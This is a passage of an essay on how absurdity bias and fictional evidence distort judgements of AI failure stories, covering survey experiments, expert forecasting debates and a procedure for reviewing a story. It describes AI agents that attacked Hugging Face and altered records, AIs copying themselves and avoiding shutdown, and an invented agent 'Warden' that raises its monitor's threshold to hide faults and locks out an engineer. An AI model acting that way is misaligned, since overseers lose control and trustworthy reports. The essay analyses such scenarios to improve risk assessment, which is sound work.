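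A change in belief after reading the news is not necessarily an error. Readers may have learned something from the headlines or been frightened by them, and comparing these readers with people who read nothing can't show which happened.

### What makes people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

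The test didn't measure what people believed, so it doesn't show that they find extinction absurd. Someone might think AI could kill everyone but choose the message about jobs because she thinks signing a petition won't prevent extinction. People also had to choose between messages, so one theme had to come last even if they found all six persuasive.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to something they have never experienced. They also think Hollywood may have made an AI takeover seem like a matter for superheroes. Any of these explanations could be true, but the test didn't vary any of them. The researchers work in advocacy and communications, so they naturally asked what moves people to act. They asked nine months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the answers may have changed since.

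### The experiment still needed

Correcting one error could encourage the other. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a study that gave people different definitions of AI. The two best definitions helped them understand that AI finds patterns in data, and made them think of it less as something sentient or conscious. This might keep people from believing in a machine that wakes up and hates them. But of the people who disagreed with the extinction statement, 5% did so because they thought AI couldn't cause harm, often on the grounds that it wasn't sentient. People who share that assumption might also dismiss Christiano's camera story after hearing a better definition, although nothing in the story needs to be conscious.

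To detect both errors, researchers should keep the mechanism of a failure story the same and change only how it sounds. All participants could read about a system that takes over the cameras its owners use to judge it, half in a plain version and half in a dramatic one. Half of each group would also see the sentence "Some people say this sounds like science fiction". Participants would then estimate the percentage chance of such a failure by a given date. Researchers would ask about worry and willingness to act afterwards, and about films at least a week earlier, so that these questions didn't affect the estimates.

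Readers might reasonably take the added sentence as a sign that somebody found the story weak. The researchers could prevent this by telling some readers that a coin toss decided whether they saw the sentence. It would then be equally likely to appear with a true story or a false one, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. If the sentence still lowered these readers' estimates, that would be absurdity bias.

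| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The science fiction label lowers estimates, even after people hear about the coin toss | Absurdity bias |
| The label lowers estimates only when people don't know about the coin toss | They treat it as a critic's opinion |
| Dramatic wording raises estimates | Vividness or a familiar plot makes the story more believable |
| Dramatic wording lowers estimates | The story now sounds too much like a film |
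| The average stays the same but estimates spread out | Some people become more sceptical and others more credulous |

If people's estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment alone had enough participants for twelve such groups.

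This experiment would show whether wording and labels change people's judgments, but not whether they make those judgments more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers could mix real incidents with invented ones. They might describe the Hugging Face attack without naming anyone, add stories like Colonel Hamilton's about the drone, and ask people how likely it is that each one happened, leaving out answers from anyone who recognised the story. The two errors would be disbelieving a real incident (wrongful rejection) and believing an invented one (wrongful acceptance). If the science fiction label made people doubt both kinds of story equally, it would not have helped them tell real incidents from invented ones.

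## Detecting the two errors in expert judgement

The coin-toss experiment would be difficult to run on AI risk specialists. They would recognise Christiano's camera story in any wording, and they know which answer their colleagues expect from them. There are also too few specialists to detect small differences. If their estimates varied as much as the public's, an experiment with 11 specialists in each group could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points, compared with five points for groups of 400 people.

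Specialists also seldom say that a story sounds silly. They give technical reasons, though these may be rationalisations too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that when somebody first mentioned the danger to him, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later wrote a report on the subject. If he had remained a sceptic, he would probably soon have found better arguments than the film, and nobody hearing them could have known that he had laughed before he found them.

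### Eight weeks of argument

Researchers can instead bring a few opponents together and have them explain their views at length. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one such study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped choose them.

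Participants debated online, and every two weeks they had a video call with an opponent in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
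| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate caused little of the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

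Stubbornness isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because people have no reason to change their views when they hear arguments they already know. Scientists who test a disputed theory together with their opponents don't always change their views either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% called the matter complicated.

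After an earlier tournament with similar results, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants might not have had time to absorb the arguments about extinction. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for concern rested on theory without real examples. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the sceptical side. One wrote that a story showing how a catastrophe could happen "is not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast".

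The concerned participants argued that progress was fast, alignment was an unsolved problem, competition made companies careless, and past frequencies were a poor guide to something unprecedented. The sceptics could repeat most of these arguments. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, complained that the other side spent too much time in like-minded circles "gaming out doom-loop scenarios". When he had to argue the other side's case, he wrote of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group, as did six of the 11 concerned participants.

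So the sceptics had listened, though a person can recite an argument accurately and still feel that it is silly. Their forecasts are more informative. They gave superhuman AI a 90% chance by 2100 and a terrible outcome a 30% chance within a thousand years, so they didn't find the basic idea absurd. They mainly doubted that it would happen soon. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

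Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this gap to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The sceptics' assumption could come from the absurdity heuristic, but forecasters have also learned from experience that assuming slow change often gives good predictions. The comparison with the mammals isn't fictional evidence, because they did die out, but it may still be a bad analogy.

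### What they said would change their minds

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would shift people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance of happening, and said it would raise her estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower her estimate of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average.

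Both sides had therefore named an observation that would shift their view. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the question, because breaking into a company is not the same as surviving attempts at shutdown. But the sceptics asked for demonstrations rather than more theory, and the attack is closer to that than anything available in 2023.

Opponents may picture different events when they read the same question. If it asks them to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine the AI defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a model that only technically meets the definition. One sceptic objected to the METR question partly because a model might have the abilities "but only barely". Both sides can then report that the event would hardly change their minds, without having considered what the other side imagined.

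Both groups also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to respond to new evidence, though it could simply be deference. Either way, the judgements of experts who watch one another shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Late forecasts

In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's problems in July 2025, about five years earlier than the specialists predicted and about ten years earlier than the superforecasters did.

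Underestimating AI in this way isn't enough to show absurdity bias. People who expect something within 13 years don't think it is absurd. They may have extrapolated from a trend that then sped up, or been cautious about every kind of progress. To show that strangeness caused the error, a researcher would need to compare forecasts of developments that past trends made equally likely, some of which sounded like science fiction and some of which sounded dull. Absurdity bias would be a good explanation if experts underestimated progress much more on the ones that sounded like science fiction, while an equal error on both would point to general caution.

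A forecast that events will come sooner than they do isn't proof that the forecaster relied on fictional evidence. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but its estimates came from a model, and a model can be wrong for reasons unrelated to fiction.

Correcting these forecasts might not settle much. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux. A sceptic who had expected the gold medal in 2035 could accept that she was wrong by ten years and still think that killing everyone is very hard.

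### Arguments made in public

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what experts said about AI as guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately broke each argument into its premises, and a third combined their results. The premises could be definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes or value judgements.

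The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and looked for premises where the two arguments conflicted. They called a conflict a root if it didn't depend on another conflict.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
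| Values | 17% | 11% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, are a typical pair. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says there would be no second chance after a failure. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and evidence could bear on both questions.

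This makes it less likely that the two camps are simply arguing about taste or morals, but it can't show what made anyone optimistic or pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed expressed reasoning, which may differ from a speaker's private reasons. Their method is also badly suited to detecting absurdity bias. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. If a guest dismissed a danger because it felt silly, the models would look for a premise that made the dismissal sensible. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had represented the speakers faithfully in 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check whether the speakers had been candid.

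### Worrying in advance

Carlsmith offers experts a way to test themselves. For years, he accepted the argument that AI was dangerous but didn't feel that it was. When he thought about nuclear war he saw charred cities, but for AI he could only come up with nanobots, which he found hard to imagine. Then AI improved about as fast as he had expected, but he became more worried. He suspects this was a mistake, because he could have predicted it.

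His argument uses a rule of probability. The probability you give something today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to give it later, weighted by how likely you are to end up at each. Suppose you are 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

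If you say 10% today because the model is still far away and doesn't feel real, you are contradicting yourself.

The rule allows you to predict which way your estimate will probably move. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you will almost certainly become more confident, but a 1% chance of dropping to zero balances this. The rule does limit the chance of a large increase, because the probability that your estimate will ever grow by a factor of x is at most 1/x. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give herself at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%. A 20% chance would by itself contribute 0.2 percentage points to the average of her possible future estimates, which is twice her present estimate.

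Carlsmith failed this test himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these estimates implied that if he faced such machines, he would put the chance of disaster at only about 8%. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would make him, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

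The argument works only if you have reason to trust your later reaction. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is in her seat, but she shouldn't raise her estimate before she leaves home. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, though he says this is a judgement call. A sceptic could reply that meeting an eerily clever machine is like watching a very good film, and that a calm estimate made at a distance is better.

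Some people should also expect their worry to rise even though their estimate is right today. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher, with the example of a boat on a river. In it, you are on the boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but will probably be safe is in the same position.

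*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* discusses the complaint that people whose belief in AI risk keeps creeping up should raise it now to where the trend is heading. In the river example this would be bad advice, since the trend from 8% to 10% isn't evidence of how big the waterfall is. But if you jump to 50% when you see no sign, the mistake is yours, because you always expected to see no sign. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that worry can also fall predictably. If disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year until 2050 and none afterwards, each safe year should make you slightly less worried.

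The rule applies equally to people who expect the worst. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is at most a 1% chance that her confidence will ever fall to 99%. Carlsmith also notices that real AI sometimes frightens people less than they expected, perhaps because they had imagined it in a stranger world than the ordinary one, where they still have back pain. A person whose fear comes from films might be able to predict this relief, and if she can, she should already be less afraid.

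Trying too hard to avoid fictional evidence can cause absurdity bias. Carlsmith once failed to imagine that people would talk to intelligent machines. He had told himself that this was the real future, not science fiction, and concluded that it couldn't resemble science fiction, so he imagined almost nothing.

These calculations are easy to take too seriously. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. Her answer has changed by a factor of ten billion only because she never had a precise number in mind, not because she learned anything. Carlsmith also warns against keeping an estimate low to be consistent with an earlier one, since it is better to admit the mistake if the earlier number was wrong.

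The conditional forecasts from 2023 will let forecasters check some of this. Say METR reports that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the median sceptic then puts the risk at 10% instead of the 1% she predicted. If no other news explains the difference, she either underestimated the danger in 2023 or is overreacting to it now, and she would still have to work out which.

### Signs of bias in a reasoned objection

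Few experts will have left such a record, but anyone who discusses a failure story with one can look for the following signs.

| Sign | In a sceptic | In a believer |
|---|---|---|
| The view survives when its stated reason is answered | Says software can't act outside its task, sees that it has, and is exactly as sure as before | Says a training method will produce deception, learns that it doesn't, and is exactly as worried |
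| The estimate changes with the wording | Lower for "the AI rebels" than for "the system blocks its operators" | Higher for "the AI rebels" |
| A detailed story rates above its own summary | Thinks progress is more likely to stall because money runs out than to stall at all | Thinks takeover through a hacked laboratory is more likely than takeover |
| A dismissed step is acceptable without AI | Accepts that a company would cheat on a test, but not that an AI would | Accepts that auditors catch dishonest people, but not that they could catch a dishonest AI |
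| No observation named in advance would change the view | Calls every incident a bug | Calls every well-behaved model a patient liar |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. People who have several reasons often give only one, so they can reasonably keep their view if that one is refuted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes such cases easier to judge by rewriting popular objections as numbered premises. One objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, partly by attracting hype and investment to AI. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, and think the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply. But a critic who concedes this needn't change her estimate of the risk, because her objection was about priorities. It helps to ask her beforehand how much her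 estimate would change if someone answered her objection.

Suppose that 80% of biased experts and 40% of unbiased ones would keep their view after losing their stated reason. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a listener who thought there was a 30% chance that an expert was biased should raise it to about 46% if the expert keeps their view. That is enough to justify asking another question, but not to accuse the expert of bias.

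Changing the wording may also change the question. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might reasonably say 1/6, since you know of only one star. If asked whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, counting the three possible stars as well. Similarly, saying that an AI "rebels" may suggest a motive that "blocks its operators" doesn't. Before calling a difference between an expert's answers bias, a tester should get the expert to agree that both phrases describe the same event.

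An expert who rates a story as more probable than its summary has committed the conjunction fallacy. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, she may have done so only because the story showed her a route to the outcome that she had overlooked. If she sees the contradiction and still keeps both numbers, that oversight no longer excuses the error.

Comparisons with cases that don't involve AI need care too. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A sceptic who says that no program could behave well just for a test is therefore wrong. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so she can accept the case and still doubt that training would produce the same behaviour by accident. If she judges the two cases differently, she should be able to name a difference like this.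 A believer who trusts auditors to catch dishonest people but not dishonest machines can likewise point out that an AI might be much cleverer than its auditors.

Experts may also be unable to name an observation in advance because some dangers would leave few early traces. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would look safe in every test. But the rule behind Carlsmith's argument still applies: if catching an AI in a deception would make someone more worried, then looking properly and not catching one must make her at least slightly less worried. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a person worried about AI say in 2018 that he would accept evidence as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. Sceptics who treat every safe year as reassuring and every incident as irrelevant break the same rule.

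### Biased and right

Each of these signs is evidence about an expert's judgement, but doesn't show how likely an AI failure is. If a sceptic gives a failure story a 2% chance in dramatic wording and 6% in plain wording, the wording has affected her judgement. The 6% figure isn't necessarily correct, though, and the right answer could be 0.1% or 40%.

Her arguments also remain as good as they were. Even if all 11 of the institute's sceptics had first dismissed the danger because it reminded them of a film, killing people in remote places would still be hard, and anyone predicting extinction would still have to explain how it could happen. Alignment would likewise be just as hard if all 11 concerned participants had got their fear from *The Terminator*.

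Bias matters more when a listener can't follow the arguments and relies only on an expert's estimate. If the expert seems biased, she should give the estimate less weight, but not treat it as evidence for the opposite view. She also needs to check the experts she agrees with, because she will miss their bias if she looks for it only in sceptics.

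## Checking a single failure story

Most people who have to judge a failure story can't question its author for eight weeks or survey hundreds of readers. A reviewer at an AI company or in government may have an afternoon and some helpful colleagues. She could use this procedure:

1. Decide whether the author claims that a failure is possible or that it is probable.
2. Rewrite the story as numbered steps, each leading to the next.
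3. Mark each step as observed, derived from a stated mechanism, or taken from a familiar plot.
4. Delete every detail that the conclusion doesn't need.
5. Look for contradictions with known facts.
6. Give separate groups a plain and a dramatic wording of the same claim and compare their probabilities. This is the paired-wording test.
7. Record the reason for any rejection, and what would reverse it.

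Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly on subjects other than AI. Nobody has tested whether reviewers who follow all seven judge stories more accurately than those who trust their instincts.

### Writing the story down

Suppose she receives this invented story:

> Late one night in Oregon, an AI agent called Warden, which looks after a company's servers, realises its masters reward silence. It raises the alarm threshold until no alarms go off, and a serious fault goes unreported. When an engineer finally investigates, Warden locks her out of the building.

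The author might mean only that rewarding an agent for a low number of reported faults could teach it to hide faults. One consistent story is enough to show that, as in the builder-breaker method. Or he might mean that a company using this method will probably end up with hidden faults. To support that claim, he needs some idea of how often each step happens. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for showing that an outcome is feasible but can be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability. One reason is that an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps seems more probable in a scenario than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A fault can also go unreported because a technician mistypes a setting or an update breaks a sensor. Neither would make a good story, but the reviewer needs to know how often such things happen before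 she blames the agent for every hidden fault.

When she asks, the author says he is forecasting that within a year, an agent trained this way will hide a serious fault by changing the program that reports faults. She writes out his steps and marks them.

| Step | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In training, the agent scores higher when the monitor reports fewer faults | Observed | The training code |
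| 2. The agent can change the monitor's settings | Observed | Its list of permissions |
| 3. In training, it raises the threshold for reporting a fault and its score improves | Derived | Changing a setting is easier than repairing a server |
| 4. Nobody notices, so training strengthens the habit | Derived | Training reinforces whatever raised the score |
| 5. In use, it does the same and hides a serious fault | Derived | Its work resembles its training |
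| 6. It locks an engineer out | Familiar plot | HAL 9000 refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered some of their own records, which supports the mechanism in step 3. But many of those agents had impossible tasks, whereas this one can earn a good score by repairing servers. The incident therefore doesn't show that the mechanism would operate here, so she shouldn't mark step 3 as observed.

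The marks show where the support for a step comes from, not how probable the step is. The author may also find a mechanism for a step that came from a film. If the agent loses points whenever an engineer resets the threshold, keeping her out would protect its score, though the author would still have to explain how the agent controls the doors.

To get a rough probability, the reviewer takes the first two steps as given. Suppose she gives step 3 a 50% chance, step 4 an 80% chance if step 3 happens, and step 5 a 50% chance if steps 3 and 4 both happen. The forecast then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

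### What the story can do without

She deletes the time, the place and the agent's name, because the fault would still go unreported if they were different. She also deletes the locked door, because the fault is already hidden by then. Finally, she cuts "realises that its masters reward silence". Like Christiano's camera story, this one doesn't need a resentful machine, and training could build a habit of silence without the agent realising that silence is rewarded.

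The cleverest details in a failure story deserve the most suspicion. Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a motive tends to make an act seem more probable when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't immediately come to mind. They compare this to a lawyer who fills in unknown facts with guesses. The guesses make her case more coherent and may make it more persuasive, but each one can only make it less probable.

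Next, the reviewer looks for contradictions. If customers complain within minutes whenever a server fails, a serious fault can't stay hidden for long. The author could reply that the fault is in the backup copies, which nobody opens until they are needed. That removes the contradiction, but the reviewer now has to ask how often backups fail and whether anyone tests them. If the agent has no permission to change the monitor, step 2 is false, but she should still ask whether it could lower the count some other way, for example by restarting a faulty server just before each check.

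### Two wordings of one claim

For the paired-wording test, both groups first read the same description of the agent's training and permissions. One group then reads a plain version:

> The agent raises the threshold for reporting a fault. Nobody notices, and a serious fault goes unreported.

The other reads a dramatic one:

> The machine turns down the alarm its masters trust. Nobody notices, and behind the calm screens a serious fault goes unreported.

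Everyone estimates the chance that this will happen within a year. A third group reads the plain version with a villain and a motive added, in which the agent has come to hate the engineers and hides the fault to punish them. The ratings below are invented.

| Version | Average rating | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 0.25 |
| Dramatic | 8% | 0.087 |
| Plain, with hatred added | 30% | 0.43 |

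As odds, 20% is 20/80 and 8% is 8/92, which differ by a factor of about 2.9. The reviewer wrote both versions and chose at random who read which, so the style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. Yet readers of the dramatic version responded as if false claims were written in that style 2.9 times as often as true ones. This gap is a sign of absurdity bias, but it doesn't show that 20% is right.

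If the dramatic version had scored 35% instead, the odds would have differed by a factor of 2.2 in the other direction. That would suggest that the familiar plot or the vivid wording had made the claim more convincing.

The 30% rating has a different fault. Adding hatred as the reason can't make the claim more probable, just as adding a motive couldn't make it more probable that Mr P. committed murder. The two ratings are therefore incoherent, and at least one must change, though not necessarily the higher one. Taking the shorter claim's rating as correct, if hatred were the reason in a quarter of such cases, the longer claim would have a probability of 5%.

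Separate groups must judge the two versions, because a person who sees both may take the plain one to mean that the agent hides a fault but doesn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Conjunction Fallacy* about the forecasters in Istanbul. Those who judged the suspension alone never saw the version with an invasion, so they can't have read theirs as "suspension but no invasion".

After collecting the ratings, the reviewer can show readers both versions and ask whether they stand by the result. Tversky and Kahneman call an error a fallacy only if most people who make it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real mistake and not just misunderstood the question. In one of their experiments, most students preferred to bet on a sequence of die rolls rather than on the same sequence with one roll removed. When another 88 students saw the arguments for each choice, 76%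 picked the shorter sequence, which was the correct choice. A similar argument was much less effective when the problem involved a personality sketch, so it may be harder to change readers' minds about a story with a villain than about a bet.

### When the test misleads

The two versions may make different claims. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that changing one detail of a scenario often changes what readers assume about the rest. For instance, people who read that a country is a democracy are more likely to think it is in Europe. The words "machine" and "masters" might make readers picture a far more advanced system than "agent" does. They might then reasonably give a lower rating because they doubt that such a system will exist within a year.

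Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about things the change shouldn't affect. The reviewer could ask both groups how capable the agent is and how many people check the monitor. If their answers differ, the ratings don't isolate the effect of the drama. Asking readers to consider a scenario in the abstract didn't solve this problem in the researchers' experiments. Stating the background details helped, but only for those details and closely related ones. Describing a situation in which chance determined the detail under study was a more thorough remedy, but it raised other difficulties.

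Even a carefully matched pair can contain a cue that readers treat as information. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) gave people identical figures for small falls in unemployment and inflation, and mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 ("got worse") to 100 ("got better"), people rated the same changes 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the party they opposed. The design can therefore detect an effect of context on judgement, but it can't show what each reader was thinking.

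Readers also fill gaps differently. If the plain version left out "nobody notices", an engineer might assume that a colleague would spot the new threshold within an hour. Readers of the dramatic version would assume from the phrase "calm screens" that nobody did. To find such gaps, the reviewer can ask a few people to list everything that must happen between one sentence and the next, then add any step they disagree about to both versions.

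Small groups can produce a large gap by chance. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 15 readers, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from 31 points lower for the dramatic version to 7 points higher. She would need about 70 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points. One extreme estimate can also distort an average. If fourteen readers average 15% and one says 90%, the group's average is 20%, so she should look at every rating as well as the averages.

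If she has only 20 colleagues, she could ask each of them to rate ten stories, five in plain wording and five in dramatic wording, without showing anyone both versions of the same story. That gives 100 ratings of each kind and accounts for some people giving higher numbers than others. It also shows whether the gap between plain and dramatic versions depends on a single phrase. She would learn more about her colleagues than about Warden, though. If she instead had two small groups read one story, a gap between their ratings would only be a reason to look at that story again.

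### Considering the opposite

The reviewer can't run the test on herself because she has read both versions. She needs another way to catch her own bias, and her impression of how biased she is won't help. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that people's confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, did not correlate with how biased they thought they were compared with others. Telling herself to ignore films may not help much either, because warnings about fiction did little for readers in earlier experiments.

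A better-supported method is to consider the opposite. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that many biases come from people failing to think about possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They tested this in two experiments with 150 people, one on evaluating evidence about social issues and the other on testing impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible. One such prompt is to ask them whether they would have thought as well of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

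If the reviewer wants to reject the Warden story because "engineers would notice", she can ask whether she would accept that objection to a story she believes. She can also write three arguments for the view she rejects. If she believes the story, these would be arguments that the agent will only repair the servers. The number three comes from an exercise in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*.

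The alternative has to be believable. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of methods for reducing bias, describes an experiment in which people saw data showing no link between a preference for risk and success as a firefighter. People who explained why a link might exist, and then why it might not, judged the data more accurately than those who explained only one possibility. A follow-up suggested that this works only if people find the second explanation plausible. Imagining that Warden becomes perfectly good is therefore unlikely to help someone who fears it will become a tyrant, because they probably won't find that outcome plausible.

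Considering the opposite has had modest effects where researchers have measured it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who started from a high figure gave a supplier an average cost rating of 6.21, compared with 5.75 for those who also considered the opposite. The first group put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 73.5%, compared with 68.2% for the second. Both differences were about 0.3 standard deviations and significant only under a one-sided test. The service ratings showed no clear difference. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts, too, were less influenced by a suggested figure if they listed arguments against it. A reviewer who has just heard a colleague say "50%" could do the same, though it would be better to write down her own estimate before asking for anyone else's.

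### Training reviewers

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of training for students, with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student showed less bias than about 60% of untrained ones. But every trial's methods had an unclear or high risk of bias, and it isn't known how far the improvement extends beyond the classroom. Representativeness was among the biases that seemed hard to overcome, which is discouraging because Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of representativeness.

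Some individual results are stronger. *Debiasing Decisions* reports medium to large effects from a single session with a computer game or a video. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave a 40-minute session to 71 national risk analysts, more than half of all those in one European country, and to 118 students. The session included an exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Confirmation bias fell in both groups (a partial eta squared of 0.109), but the analysts still showed it on at least 35% of the test items. The study had no untrained comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice.

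Calibration training teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right, usually by having them make estimates and then showing them the answers. Swaryandini told EducationHQ that overconfidence was relatively easy to shift. Her team thinks people remember the times they were right and could become more accurate with proper feedback (University of Queensland, 2025). Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained, give very accurate probabilities of rain. But the review of debiasing methods cites another study that found forecasters were more overconfident than university students about general knowledge.

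Other skills may not transfer either. Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020), in *‘Consider the Opposite’*, taught the technique to university students in an experiment with 132 participants. Those who practised with feedback did better on the kind of problem they had practised, but no better on problems involving other biases. A reviewer should therefore practise on failure stories, and on questions that will soon have answers, such as whether an agent will alter a log in next month's test. She can score her answers to those questions, but a good score won't prove that she can estimate the risk of extinction well.

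### Recording a rejection

Someone keeping score needs a record, and knowing that she must write one may improve her judgement. The review describes groups choosing an employee for a home for young offenders. Groups that expected to explain their decision in a letter considered more of the applicants' attributes, and did so more consistently.

The record should also include what would prove the reviewer wrong. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* tested instructions of this kind in a simulated police investigation. Participants told to focus on the evidence also proposed more steps that could disprove a theory, although nobody had asked them to. The experiment measured what participants proposed, not whether they found the culprit, and the researchers who classified the proposals often disagreed.

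"Too far-fetched" would be a useless entry for the Warden story, because no event could clearly reverse it. Suppose the reviewer finds that the company has withdrawn the agent's permission to change the monitor. She could write:

- **Claim:** within a year, the agent will hide a serious fault by changing the monitor's settings.
- **Verdict:** rejected as a forecast for this company, but still a possible failure of the training method.
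- **Reason:** the agent can't change the settings, and two engineers found no other way for it to lower the count without repairing a server.
- **What would reverse this:** the agent regains that permission, or it lowers the count in a test while the faults remain.

If a software update restores the permission in March, anyone who reads the entry will know to check the story again, even if the reviewer remembers only that it sounded like a film.
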